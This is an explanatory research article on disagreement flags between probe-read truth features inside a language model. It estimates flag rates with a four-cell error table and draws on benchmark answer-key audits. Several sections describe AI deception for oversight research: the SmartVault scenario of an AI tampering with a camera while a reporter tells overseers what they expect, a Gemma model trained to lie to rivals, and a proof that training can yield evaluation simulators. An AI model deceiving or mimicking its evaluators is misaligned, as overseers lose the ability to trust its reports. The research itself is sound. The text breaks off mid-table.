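# Disagreement between candidate truth features: how often flags would fire, and what abstaining costs on frontier questions

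## What are candidate truth features, and what does a disagreement flag do?

While a language model reads a sentence, its internal numbers carry information about grammar, tone, topic and, in many tests, whether the sentence is true. Safety researchers would like to read the information about truth directly, because a model's written answer can be wrong or evasive. But a model may carry several internal signals, called candidate truth features, that all appear to track truth where people can check and disagree where people cannot. One proposed response is a disagreement flag. When the candidates differ on a question, the system flags the question and endorses no answer to it.

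The question of whether a conjecture in geometry is true illustrates the choice. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Grids give many such pairs, and he conjectured that no other arrangement does much better. OpenAI's researchers say that most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, as 南 (2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved it.

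Nobody has published a reading of that model's internal signals, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose one signal pointed to "no" and tracked the model's own conclusion, while another pointed to "yes" and tracked what mathematicians would have expected. Suppose also that the model's overseers had no proof and did not know which signal was which. If they trusted the "no" signal, they would be right. If they trusted the "yes" signal, they would repeat an error nearly eighty years old. If they abstained, meaning they endorsed neither answer, they would avoid the error but miss the discovery.

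Both signals in this story are candidate truth features because each behaves like truth on every check people can make, so either might be the one the overseers want. The model-belief feature follows what the model represents as true, which can be wrong. The human-belief feature follows informed human belief, meaning what capable people would conclude given the available evidence and time to think, and sometimes that conclusion is "we do not know".

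### Reading truth from a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of them for every word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as "true", from such a list. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and treats a high total as "true". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image classifiers, and that Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truth of statements in 2023.

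Finding the weights normally takes examples with known answers. A simple method is to subtract the average activations for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones, and use the difference as the weights. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, did this for the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe reached an AUROC of 0.815. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" instead, the same probe fell to 0.650. They then removed from it a few directions that track how the model has to phrase its reply, and it recovered to 0.802. The original probe had therefore captured information about correctness, but mixed it with information about phrasing. Because Jang and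 colleagues scored their probes against benchmark labels, the result doesn't show whether the probes track the model's own belief or its estimate of what informed people believe.

Probes can also learn a property other than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified statements about Spanish–English translation with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% from the wording alone. That is hard to explain unless the probes had found something general. But when the probe on a 13-billion-parameter model was trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" ones, it was right 7% of the time. A probe that had learned "the first number is the bigger one" would fail in this way.

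Label-free probing does not use known answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search, which turns each yes/no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one "no". Since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, the search looks for a probe that gives the two confident and opposite scores. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the pair, the search minimises [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

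Respecting negation is a weak demand, though. Whether a well-read person would believe a statement also flips when someone negates it, and whether a political party would endorse it roughly does too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods and methods trained on easy labelled examples by asking for the factual correctness of fact-checked political claims. Except for one family of combined probes, every method gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than the facts. The paper lists human beliefs among the features that methods might track better than truth in the same way, but its experiments used stand-ins for them, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one of two solutions.

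### The SmartVault

The standard illustration of the worry about human belief comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI that runs a high-security building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen.

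So the overseers add a component, the reporter, which has access to the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

- The direct translator takes the AI's own picture of the situation and converts it into human terms. If the AI tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up whether they fall inside the vault.
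- The human simulator takes only the video and the list of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In the training situations, people see what is really going on, so the two reporters give identical answers and training has no basis for preferring either. After invisible tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the labellers make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and so fits the data better than the direct translator.

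The ambiguity in the SmartVault thought experiment also appears in measurements. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be detecting either one. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rival conversations, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. In another model, two probes that were both flawless on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

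This is a very clean case of two surviving candidates, but it has two limits. First, the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. Second, Jayabahu could tell the good probe from the bad one because he knew the bit, but no one could check the probes this way on a question that nobody can answer yet.

### Burns's argument that little remains to be chosen

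Collin Burns, the first author of the contrast-consistent search paper, argued in 2022 that the ambiguity might be small enough to manage. His argument about a future language model that knows much more than people do runs roughly as follows.

1. Such a model will represent whether a statement is actually true, because this helps it predict text. True passages tend to continue with more true sentences.
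2. It will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. "Is this true?" and "Would a person think this is true?" are useful on almost any page. "Would Bill Gates think this is true?" is rarely worth computing unless the prompt brings him up.
3. Researchers can list these features. They run a search like the one above, then run it again for a feature that also passes the consistency test but does not correlate with the first, and so on.
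4. One entry on the finished list is the model's own belief. Picking it out takes perhaps 1 to 3 bits of information, which corresponds to a list of two to eight candidates.

Burns thought that even 1,024 candidates (10 bits) would leave the problem much the same. He gave the first step about a 75 to 80 percent chance of being true, mostly because the prompt or the training could be adjusted to make it true. He also allowed that the candidates might include a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. The rest of the argument depends heavily on there being few candidates, which is open to doubt.

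Burns proposed choosing one feature from his list of candidates. His main test is to look for the feature that stays confident on questions where the human-belief feature drops to "don't know". Choosing is easy when someone can label a handful of contested cases. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that trains two classifiers to fit the same labels while differing elsewhere, and 16 extra labels were enough to pick the better one. But nobody could have supplied the labels for a question like Erdős's before the disproof. The flag rule uses Burns's list without choosing a feature from it.

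### The flag rule

As a procedure, the rule has four steps:

1. List the candidate truth features in the model.
2. Drop every candidate that fails on trusted labels, meaning questions whose answers people have firmly established.
3. On each new question, compare the answers of the candidates that remain.
4. If they agree, give that answer. If they differ, flag the question and abstain.

This idea is not new in machine learning. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call it the unanimity principle. They motivate it with a user who asks how many painkillers to take and is better off hearing "don't know" than a wrong number. Khosravani (2026) uses a current version in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*. The general theory comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective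 Classification*. They proved that if the correct classifier is among those that fit the labels, answering only when all of them agree produces no errors, because a unanimous answer must match the correct classifier's answer. They also proved that no other error-free strategy answers more questions.

Only some of this carries over to truth features. Burns hoped that one feature on the list would represent what the model believes. If one does, any answer that all the features agree on is one the model believes, but it may still be false.

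The length of the list matters too. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any learner that must never err has to reject every question. A flag rule that kept every linear probe compatible with the labels could also reject everything, so it needs Burns's short list just as much as his own proposal does. With a finite list, the theory guarantees that the share of answered questions approaches 100% as labels accumulate, provided the labelled questions and the new ones come from the same pool. Here the labels come from questions people can check, while the questions of interest are ones they can't. The no-error argument still holds in that case, but there is no longer a guarantee about how many questions get answered.

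If a trusted label is wrong and the model-belief feature gives the right answer, a strict filter in step 2 discards that feature and keeps the human-belief feature. Labelling mistakes cause the same problem in SmartVault. Khani and colleagues handle bad labels by tolerating a fixed number of mismatches, but then more candidates survive and the system answers fewer questions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports how abstaining affects accuracy under a similar rule, which compares four separate models instead of features inside one. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the panel was 73.4% accurate when it answered everything. When it answered only if all four models agreed, it answered 53.4% of the problems and its accuracy rose to 92.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models made the same errors. Candidate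 features inside a single model could also share errors, and a disagreement flag would not catch those.

Whether the rule is worth having depends on the flag rate, which is the share of questions on which the surviving candidates disagree, and on the value of the answers the system withholds. The flag rate doesn't capture that value, because "Is 7 larger than 5?" and "Is Erdős's conjecture true?" each count once. Settled questions are those on which informed people hold a confident answer, right or wrong. Frontier questions are those that informed people cannot yet answer reliably but a strong model may. No developer appears to run a system of this kind, so estimates have to come from arithmetic and from measured disagreement between people and models. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 questions are frontier questions, and that the system flags 1% of the settled questions and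 60% of the frontier ones. It would then flag 99 settled questions and 60 frontier questions, or about 1.6% of the total. Even at that low overall rate, the 60 withheld frontier answers could include most of what people wanted from the model.

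## When do the model's belief and informed human belief disagree?

The 1% and 60% flag rates in that illustration were assumptions. A better estimate needs three numbers: how often informed people are wrong, how often the model is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same question. For yes/no questions, simple arithmetic on these numbers gives the flag rate.

Suppose the trusted labels rule out every candidate except the model-belief feature and the human-belief feature, and a probe reads each perfectly. Suppose also, for now, that informed people always lean one way or the other.

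### The four-cell table

Let h be the share of questions that informed people get wrong, m the share the model gets wrong, and b the share both get wrong. Each question belongs in one of four cells.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 1 − h − m + b (no flag) | m − b (flag) |
| People wrong | h − b (flag) | b (no flag) |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when people and the model are both wrong, they agree and the system raises no flag. Flags come only from the cells where exactly one side is wrong. Adding those cells gives

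flag rate = (h − b) + (m − b) = h + m − 2b

and, among the flagged questions,

share where people are wrong = (h − b) / (h + m − 2b).

This share is above one half whenever h is larger than m, regardless of b. So if the model is more accurate than informed people on some set of questions, most flags on that set withhold correct model answers.

Even when b is unknown, h and m limit the flag rate. The overlap b can't be larger than the smaller of h and m. At that maximum, the more accurate side never errs alone, and the flag rate falls to |h − m|. If people and the model never err on the same question, b is zero and the flag rate rises to h + m. This is possible only if h + m is at most 1. Above that, some errors have to coincide, and the maximum flag rate is 2 − h − m. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derived the same limits for the agreement rate, which is 1 minus the flag rate, in *Beyond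 accuracy*, a study of whether people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures.

### A settled case and a frontier case

The numbers in the top three rows below are illustrative, and the rest follow from them.

| | Settled questions | Frontier questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People wrong (h) | 3% | 40% |
| Model wrong (m) | 1% | 15% |
| Both wrong (b) | 0.5% | 8% |
| Only people wrong | 2.5% | 32% |
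| Only the model wrong | 0.5% | 7% |
| Flag rate | 3% | 39% |
| Share of flags where people are wrong | 83% | 82% |
| Limits on the flag rate if b is unknown | 2% to 4% | 25% to 55% |

Flags are 13 times as common on the frontier questions as on the settled ones, but people are wrong in almost the same share of flags. That share depends only on how often people err alone compared with how often the model does, and I chose numbers that make people err alone about 5 times as often as the model in both columns. This ratio could easily be different. If people were wrong on 1% of the settled questions and the model on 3%, with the same overlap, the system would still flag 3% of them, but people would be wrong in only 17% of the flags.

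The 3% figure is also more sensitive to measurement error than the 39% figure, because real disagreement is rarer on settled questions. If each probe misread its feature on a random 1% of questions, the flag rate would rise from 39% to 39.4% on frontier questions and from 3% to 4.9% on settled ones. About four in ten of the flags on settled questions would then come from misreadings where people and the model agree.

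### How much do the errors overlap?

If people and the model made their errors independently, b would equal h times m. In an example from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items by chance alone. High agreement between accurate observers is therefore weak evidence that they reason alike.

Under independence, b would be 0.03% in the settled case, and the flag rate would be 3.9%, close to its upper limit. The table's value of b, 0.5%, is about 17 times as large. In the frontier case, independence would give a b of 6% and a flag rate of 43%.

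Model and human errors are likely to overlap more than independence predicts, because some questions are hard for everyone and models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes both points about doctors and language models. It also cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together substantially more often than independence predicted.

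Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to fill in the same four cells before they adopt a model. In their worked example, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in just 0.71% of cases, so the actual overlap is 2.1 times as large. Amoei and colleagues advise against aiming for as much agreement as possible, because two parties can agree on a wrong answer. A larger b makes disagreement flags rarer, but it also leaves more wrong answers unflagged.

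Geirhos and colleagues measure overlap with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two sides err on exactly the same items. It fits neatly into the flag formula:

flag rate = (1 − κ) × (h + m − 2hm).

The expression in the second bracket is the flag rate under independence. κ is about 0.24 in the settled case above and about 0.09 in the frontier case.

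The measured overlap between human and model errors varies a lot. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared the majority answers of three paid raters with those of Claude Sonnet on 3,957 safety-related items. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items and only the model on 15.5%, giving a κ of about 0.39. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a majority vote of experts with a pair of fine-tuned models on 89 research pitches in management. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. That gives a κ of about 0.03, so the errors were close to independent.

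Neither result measures informed human belief as defined here. The raters in the larger study were online workers, and 89 pitches is a small sample. But the results show that we can't estimate the flag rate by assuming the same overlap for every subject.

### Questions with more than two answers

On a multiple-choice question, people and the model can both be wrong and still disagree by picking different wrong answers. If s is the share of joint errors on which they pick the same wrong answer, the flag rate becomes h + m − b(1 + s). With only two options, s is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one, h + m − 2b.

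*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured s for pairs of language models. On one leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%.

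With s at 60%, the flag rate would rise from 39% to 42.2% on frontier questions and from 3% to 3.2% on settled ones. Abstaining on the extra flagged questions would withhold no correct answers, because neither side had one. A person and a model may also give the same wrong answer less often than two models do. Shi and colleagues found that human and model errors were less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two different models (0.60), but they measured whether both sides were wrong, not whether both gave the same wrong answer.

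### What if experts have no view?

Informed people often have no confident answer to a frontier question. The human-belief feature should then be near 50%, and the four-cell table has no cell for this case.

We call a feature confident when its probe assigns a probability above 90% or below 10%. The contradiction rule flags a question only when both features are confident and give opposite answers. The confidence-gap rule also flags questions where one feature is confident and the other is unsure.

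The choice between these rules can matter more than any of the error rates. In a hypothetical set of 100 frontier questions, experts hold a view on 40. The model is confident on all 100 and contradicts the experts on 8 of the 40. The contradiction rule flags only those 8, while the confidence-gap rule also flags the 60 on which experts have no view, for a total of 68.

Under the contradiction rule, the system answers each of the 60 questions using only the confident candidate, because the other is unsure. This amounts to applying, one question at a time, Burns's test, which looks for the feature that stays confident where human belief drops to "don't know". The overseers are then relying on a single feature, which the flag was supposed to avoid. If that feature tracks something other than the model's belief, such as what a misaligned AI would say, the system still outputs that feature's answers.

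The confidence-gap rule avoids this, but it limits the system to the 32 questions on which the model and the experts agree. Those answers could still help someone who isn't an expert. Experts would learn nothing new from them, though, and learning something new is the main reason to ask a superhuman model a frontier question.

The contradiction rule also withholds discoveries that overturn a confident consensus, though it allows new answers where experts are undecided. In the Erdős example, both rules would have withheld the correct answer because most mathematicians already held the opposite view.

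These counts also depend on the cutoffs. Suppose the human-belief feature gives a statement an 85% chance of being true and the model-belief feature gives it 95%. With a 90% cutoff, the confidence-gap rule flags the question even though both features rate the statement as likely true. An 80% cutoff removes that flag, but it also counts less extreme probabilities as confident, which turns some confidence gaps into contradictions.

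A system could ignore uncertainty and round each feature to yes or no. On the 60 questions without an expert view, the human-belief feature would then be roughly random and differ from the model's answer about half the time. That would produce about 30 flags, which together with the 8 real contradictions makes 38, very close to the 39% in the frontier case above. A flag rate of that size could therefore come from confident disagreement between people and the model, or mostly from random rounding on questions where people had no opinion.

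### Why correct labels cannot separate the two features

The flag rule uses trusted labels to remove bad candidates, but no number of labels can remove the human-belief feature and make flags unnecessary. People can only supply a correct label for a question they get right, and the human-belief feature matches the label on those questions.

This restricts the labels to the top row of the four-cell table. In that row, the human-belief feature matches every label, and the model-belief feature matches every label except on questions that only the model gets wrong. So of the two features, correct labels can count against only the model-belief feature. In the settled case, that feature would be wrong on about five of 1,000 such labels, and a strict filter would discard it.

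The evidence against the human-belief feature is in the cell where people are wrong and the model is right, but that cell has no trusted labels. If someone works out the right answer to one of its questions and convinces everyone else, informed belief becomes correct and the question moves to the top row.

Overseers could use only labels that the model also gets right. The filter would then keep the model-belief feature, but both features would match every label, so the labels couldn't be used to tell them apart.

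Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two properties have identical labels on every example used to train a probe. In his game with allies and rivals, the two properties are the true bit and the answer the game prescribes, which coincide in every ally conversation. If one researcher trains a "truth" probe on ally conversations and another trains a "prescribed answer" probe on them, both use the same activations, labels and procedure, so they get the same probe under different names.

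In rival conversations, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROC for detecting truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.080 for truth therefore scores 0.920 for the prescribed answer. Its output is highly informative, but the feature it detects may not be the one the researcher named it after.

The labels also don't determine which property a probe will follow. The two probes described earlier, both flawless with allies, read Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights. Jayabahu varied the instructions in the model's system prompt. Under one version of the prompt, a new probe he trained on ally conversations scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe he had trained under a reference prompt scored 0.986.

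Across 14 versions of the prompt, newly trained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the reused probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. But reusing a probe isn't a reliable fix. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both kinds of conversation to a task where the model had to infer the bit, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while probes retrained on that task reached 1.000.

If a model contains two perfectly aliased features, we can't tell them apart using labels on which they agree, but perfect aliasing doesn't prove that there are two. Jayabahu's remedy, training on rival conversations as well, requires labelled examples of deception. As he points out, someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone may have none. Separating model belief from informed human belief is harder still, because it would require labelled questions that informed people get wrong.

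### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training an AI system with feedback. They represent the training setup as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the system's answer and its reward, and whose arrows show what depends on what. If developers can't observe a fact, the reward depends on what the evaluator believes about it, not directly on the fact itself.

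In this framework, an honest system gives the answer it considers most likely, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator considers most likely. The human simulator in the SmartVault story is an example of an evaluation simulator.

The theorem considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes on the training situations but does make mistakes somewhere else. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent among all systems that perform perfectly in training. Under those conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof runs as follows:

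1. Take two possible goals for the system: giving the true answer, and matching the evaluator's answer.
2. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. A system with the second goal therefore earns full marks in training, and an indifferent training method may return it.
4. Outside training, there is some question that the evaluator gets wrong. On that question, the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

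Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that performs perfectly in training is an evaluation simulator. This refines the argument by Christiano and colleagues that labelling mistakes favor the human simulator. If labellers press the wrong button at random 5% of the time, the truth is still the best guess about their label, so honest answers still earn the most reward. But if labellers reliably fall for the same trick, the best guess about their label is the wrong answer.

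The impossibility theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that a training method might return any system with full marks. Under that assumption, it is enough to show that a bad system can get full marks. Actual training methods may favor some of these systems over others, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the evaluation simulator. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training prefer the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data equally well, but found each of their proposals insufficient.

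Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions probably wouldn't help. If the system's concepts don't correspond to human ones, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

More importantly, the theorem covers only feedback based on a system's behavior. Probes read activations, and researchers can compare probes on questions that have no labels. Burns's test does this, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

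## How often would flags fire on questions experts consider settled?

Nobody has used probes to measure how often people and a model disagree about settled questions. The nearest measurements come from checks of the answer keys for language model tests. An answer key records what the test's makers believe is correct, so a model that contradicts the key is disagreeing with people. When an expert reviews the disagreement, we also learn which answer was right.

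These audits compare written answers, not internal signals. Most also skip questions where the model and the answer key agree, so they can't find the questions that both get wrong (share b in the four-cell table).

### Simple questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older tests, most of which leading models had nearly mastered. They gave each question to several models, and a person inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. If only the key was wrong, they corrected it. If the question was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, they removed it. They call the cleaned tests "platinum" benchmarks.

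One of the fifteen is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Of the 300 questions in the sample, 26 were badly written and one had a wrong key. That is 9%, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5%. One of the badly written questions starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty. Across the fourteen tests without images, the counts add up to 3,062 questions, of which 310 (about 10%) were too badly written to keep and 26 (under 1%) were sound but had a wrong key.

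The models also made many real mistakes. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested in January 2025 failed to work out that "it" was the coffee.

Newer models still make some mistakes of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. If a mistake disappears on a second try, the model may have slipped while writing its answer, and its model-belief feature might still be correct. Error rates from written answers could therefore overstate m, the share of questions on which the model's belief is wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception,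 so these rates may not apply to factual questions in text.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answer keys are much more common in harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that each question has a known, unambiguous solution that is easy to verify. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used AI and human reviewers to check the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

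HLE's makers ran their own check in response and revised their paper. On a health-focused subset, they found that experts disagreed with the answer key 18% of the time, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. Much of the dispute over the error rate may therefore depend on how many experts have to object to an answer before it counts as an error.

HLE's question selection also raised its error rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a question went to expert reviewers only if leading models had failed to answer it correctly. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models answer 80% of the rest correctly. The filter keeps nearly all the questions with wrong keys but only a fifth of the others, so wrong keys make up about 13%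 of what remains. The reviewers were unlikely to catch most of them, since they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. HLE's error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often informed people are wrong about ordinary settled questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, using expert reviewers and eight attempts by each of several models. They accepted 668 questions as released and repaired another 1,143. The repairs fixed missing assumptions and unclear wording as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys. The other 689 (28%) remained undecided because experts disagreed, the question needed unusual assumptions, or the auditors lacked the right expertise.

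HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a set of 1,000 questions that the makers cleaned with input from research communities. If the cleaning worked, a disagreement with the new answer key is better evidence that the model is wrong than a disagreement with the original one.

The most detailed breakdown of who was at fault covers physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol questions from several tests and asked physicists to review those on which the original grading rejected its answers. The results for four of the tests were:

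| Test | Questions | Contested | Faulty question or key | Grading error | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

In most of the grading errors, the model's answer was equivalent to the key's but written in a different form. On one question about the tension in a rope, the model's answer was P/(3√6) and the key's was √6P/18, which are equal. These cases would not trigger a disagreement flag, because both features evaluate the same statement.

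UGPhysics is the closest of the four to a sample of settled questions, since it covers undergraduate physics and Ansari and colleagues drew the 100 questions at random. Apart from the three grading errors, the model and the answer key disagreed on 19 of the 100 questions. The reviewers blamed the question or the key in 18 of those 19 cases.

The table overstates how reliable the model would be under a flag rule. On HLE physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts, and a question counted as contested only if every attempt failed. On the 116 HLE questions that survived the audit, a single attempt was wrong 21% of the time, or on about 25 questions, compared with the 8 model errors in the table. Reviewers also blamed the test whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model's answer was wrong too.

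The verdicts are uncertain. Reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review before they decided, which may have swayed them. Two people reviewed 84 of the contested HLE questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the test and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

### Errors that experts miss in their own work

Checks by other people can badly underestimate how often experts are wrong. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A later AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI said in a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that it believed most of these flags were valid. In June it released an update that addressed errors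 in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That is about eight times the earlier estimate. The two reviews may have used different standards, but only a large difference would explain the whole gap.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for physicists' own calculations. It collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and its contributor already had a solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50.

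Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after the corrections all of those answers were right. The one remaining failure was on a problem that asks for an equation producing a given curve, where the intended solution plays on the wording of the question.

In this test, almost every initial disagreement between Astra and an expert turned out to be the expert's mistake. Chandra and colleagues say only that there were "several" such cases, so we can't calculate an exact rate. They also rechecked only the answers that differed, so the key could still contain errors that Astra shared with an expert.

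Published papers provide another measure of how often a model is right when it objects to experts' work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then to remove objections it judged to be false alarms. The researchers checked all 316 remaining objections in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%.

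Many of these mistakes have little to do with what the papers' writers believed, since someone can type a minus sign instead of a plus without believing the wrong formula. The reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes serious enough to change a result or mislead a reader. The sample also favored flawed papers, because each of the 60 contained at least one mistake the model had marked as potentially serious.

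Most of the model's objections were right, but it also missed mistakes. To estimate how many, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the model found 60% of them.

### Why an answer key differs from informed human belief

An answer key may be the work of one person, who may have made a mistake. One HLE physics question gives the angles at which two observers see four stars and asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2, but 1 minus a cosine is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative. The model gave 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed. Informed people with time to think would reject this key, so the human-belief feature should agree with the model and no flag should fire.

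Another question, from UGPhysics, asks whether an object on a spring, slowed by a resistive force, can ever return to its rest position faster when the resistance is below a critical level. The model answered yes, but the answer key has no. Textbooks teach that critical resistance gives the fastest return without overshooting, but the question doesn't mention overshooting, so the reviewer sided with the model. A feature that tracks physicists' first reaction might favor no, while one that tracks their considered view should favor yes.

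How we read all of the audits depends on what the human-belief feature tracks. When reviewers confirm that an answer key is wrong and the model is right, they agree with the model, so many of these cases would not be flagged if the feature tracks what people conclude after careful thought. Most would be flagged if it tracks the answers people usually write down.

However, the reviewers had usually seen the model's answer. The physicists in TheoPhysEval believed their original solutions until Astra contradicted them, and might otherwise have kept believing them. Whether such a case counts as a disagreement depends on whether the "available evidence" in the definition of informed human belief includes the model's work.

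Some contested questions have no right answer. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gives neither its speed nor the distance. The answer key gives 33 nanoseconds, while the model replied that the information was insufficient. If the human-belief feature gave a confident reading for the key's answer and the model-belief feature gave an uncertain one, the confidence-gap rule would flag the question but the contradiction rule would not. Abstaining on this question would not withhold a correct answer.

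Unclear questions could account for a large share of flags. In the tests that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, badly written questions outnumbered wrong answer keys by about 12 to 1. A system that answers ordinary users would probably receive many unclear questions too, so a high flag rate could reflect poor wording more than disagreement about facts.

### How flags change meaning as models improve

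Even if people stay equally accurate, a flag means something different for a strong model than for a weak one. Take the earlier settled case, in which people are wrong on 3% of questions and both sides are wrong on 0.5% (b), and change only the model's error rate (m):

| Model wrong (m) | Flag rate | Share of flags where people are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 21% |
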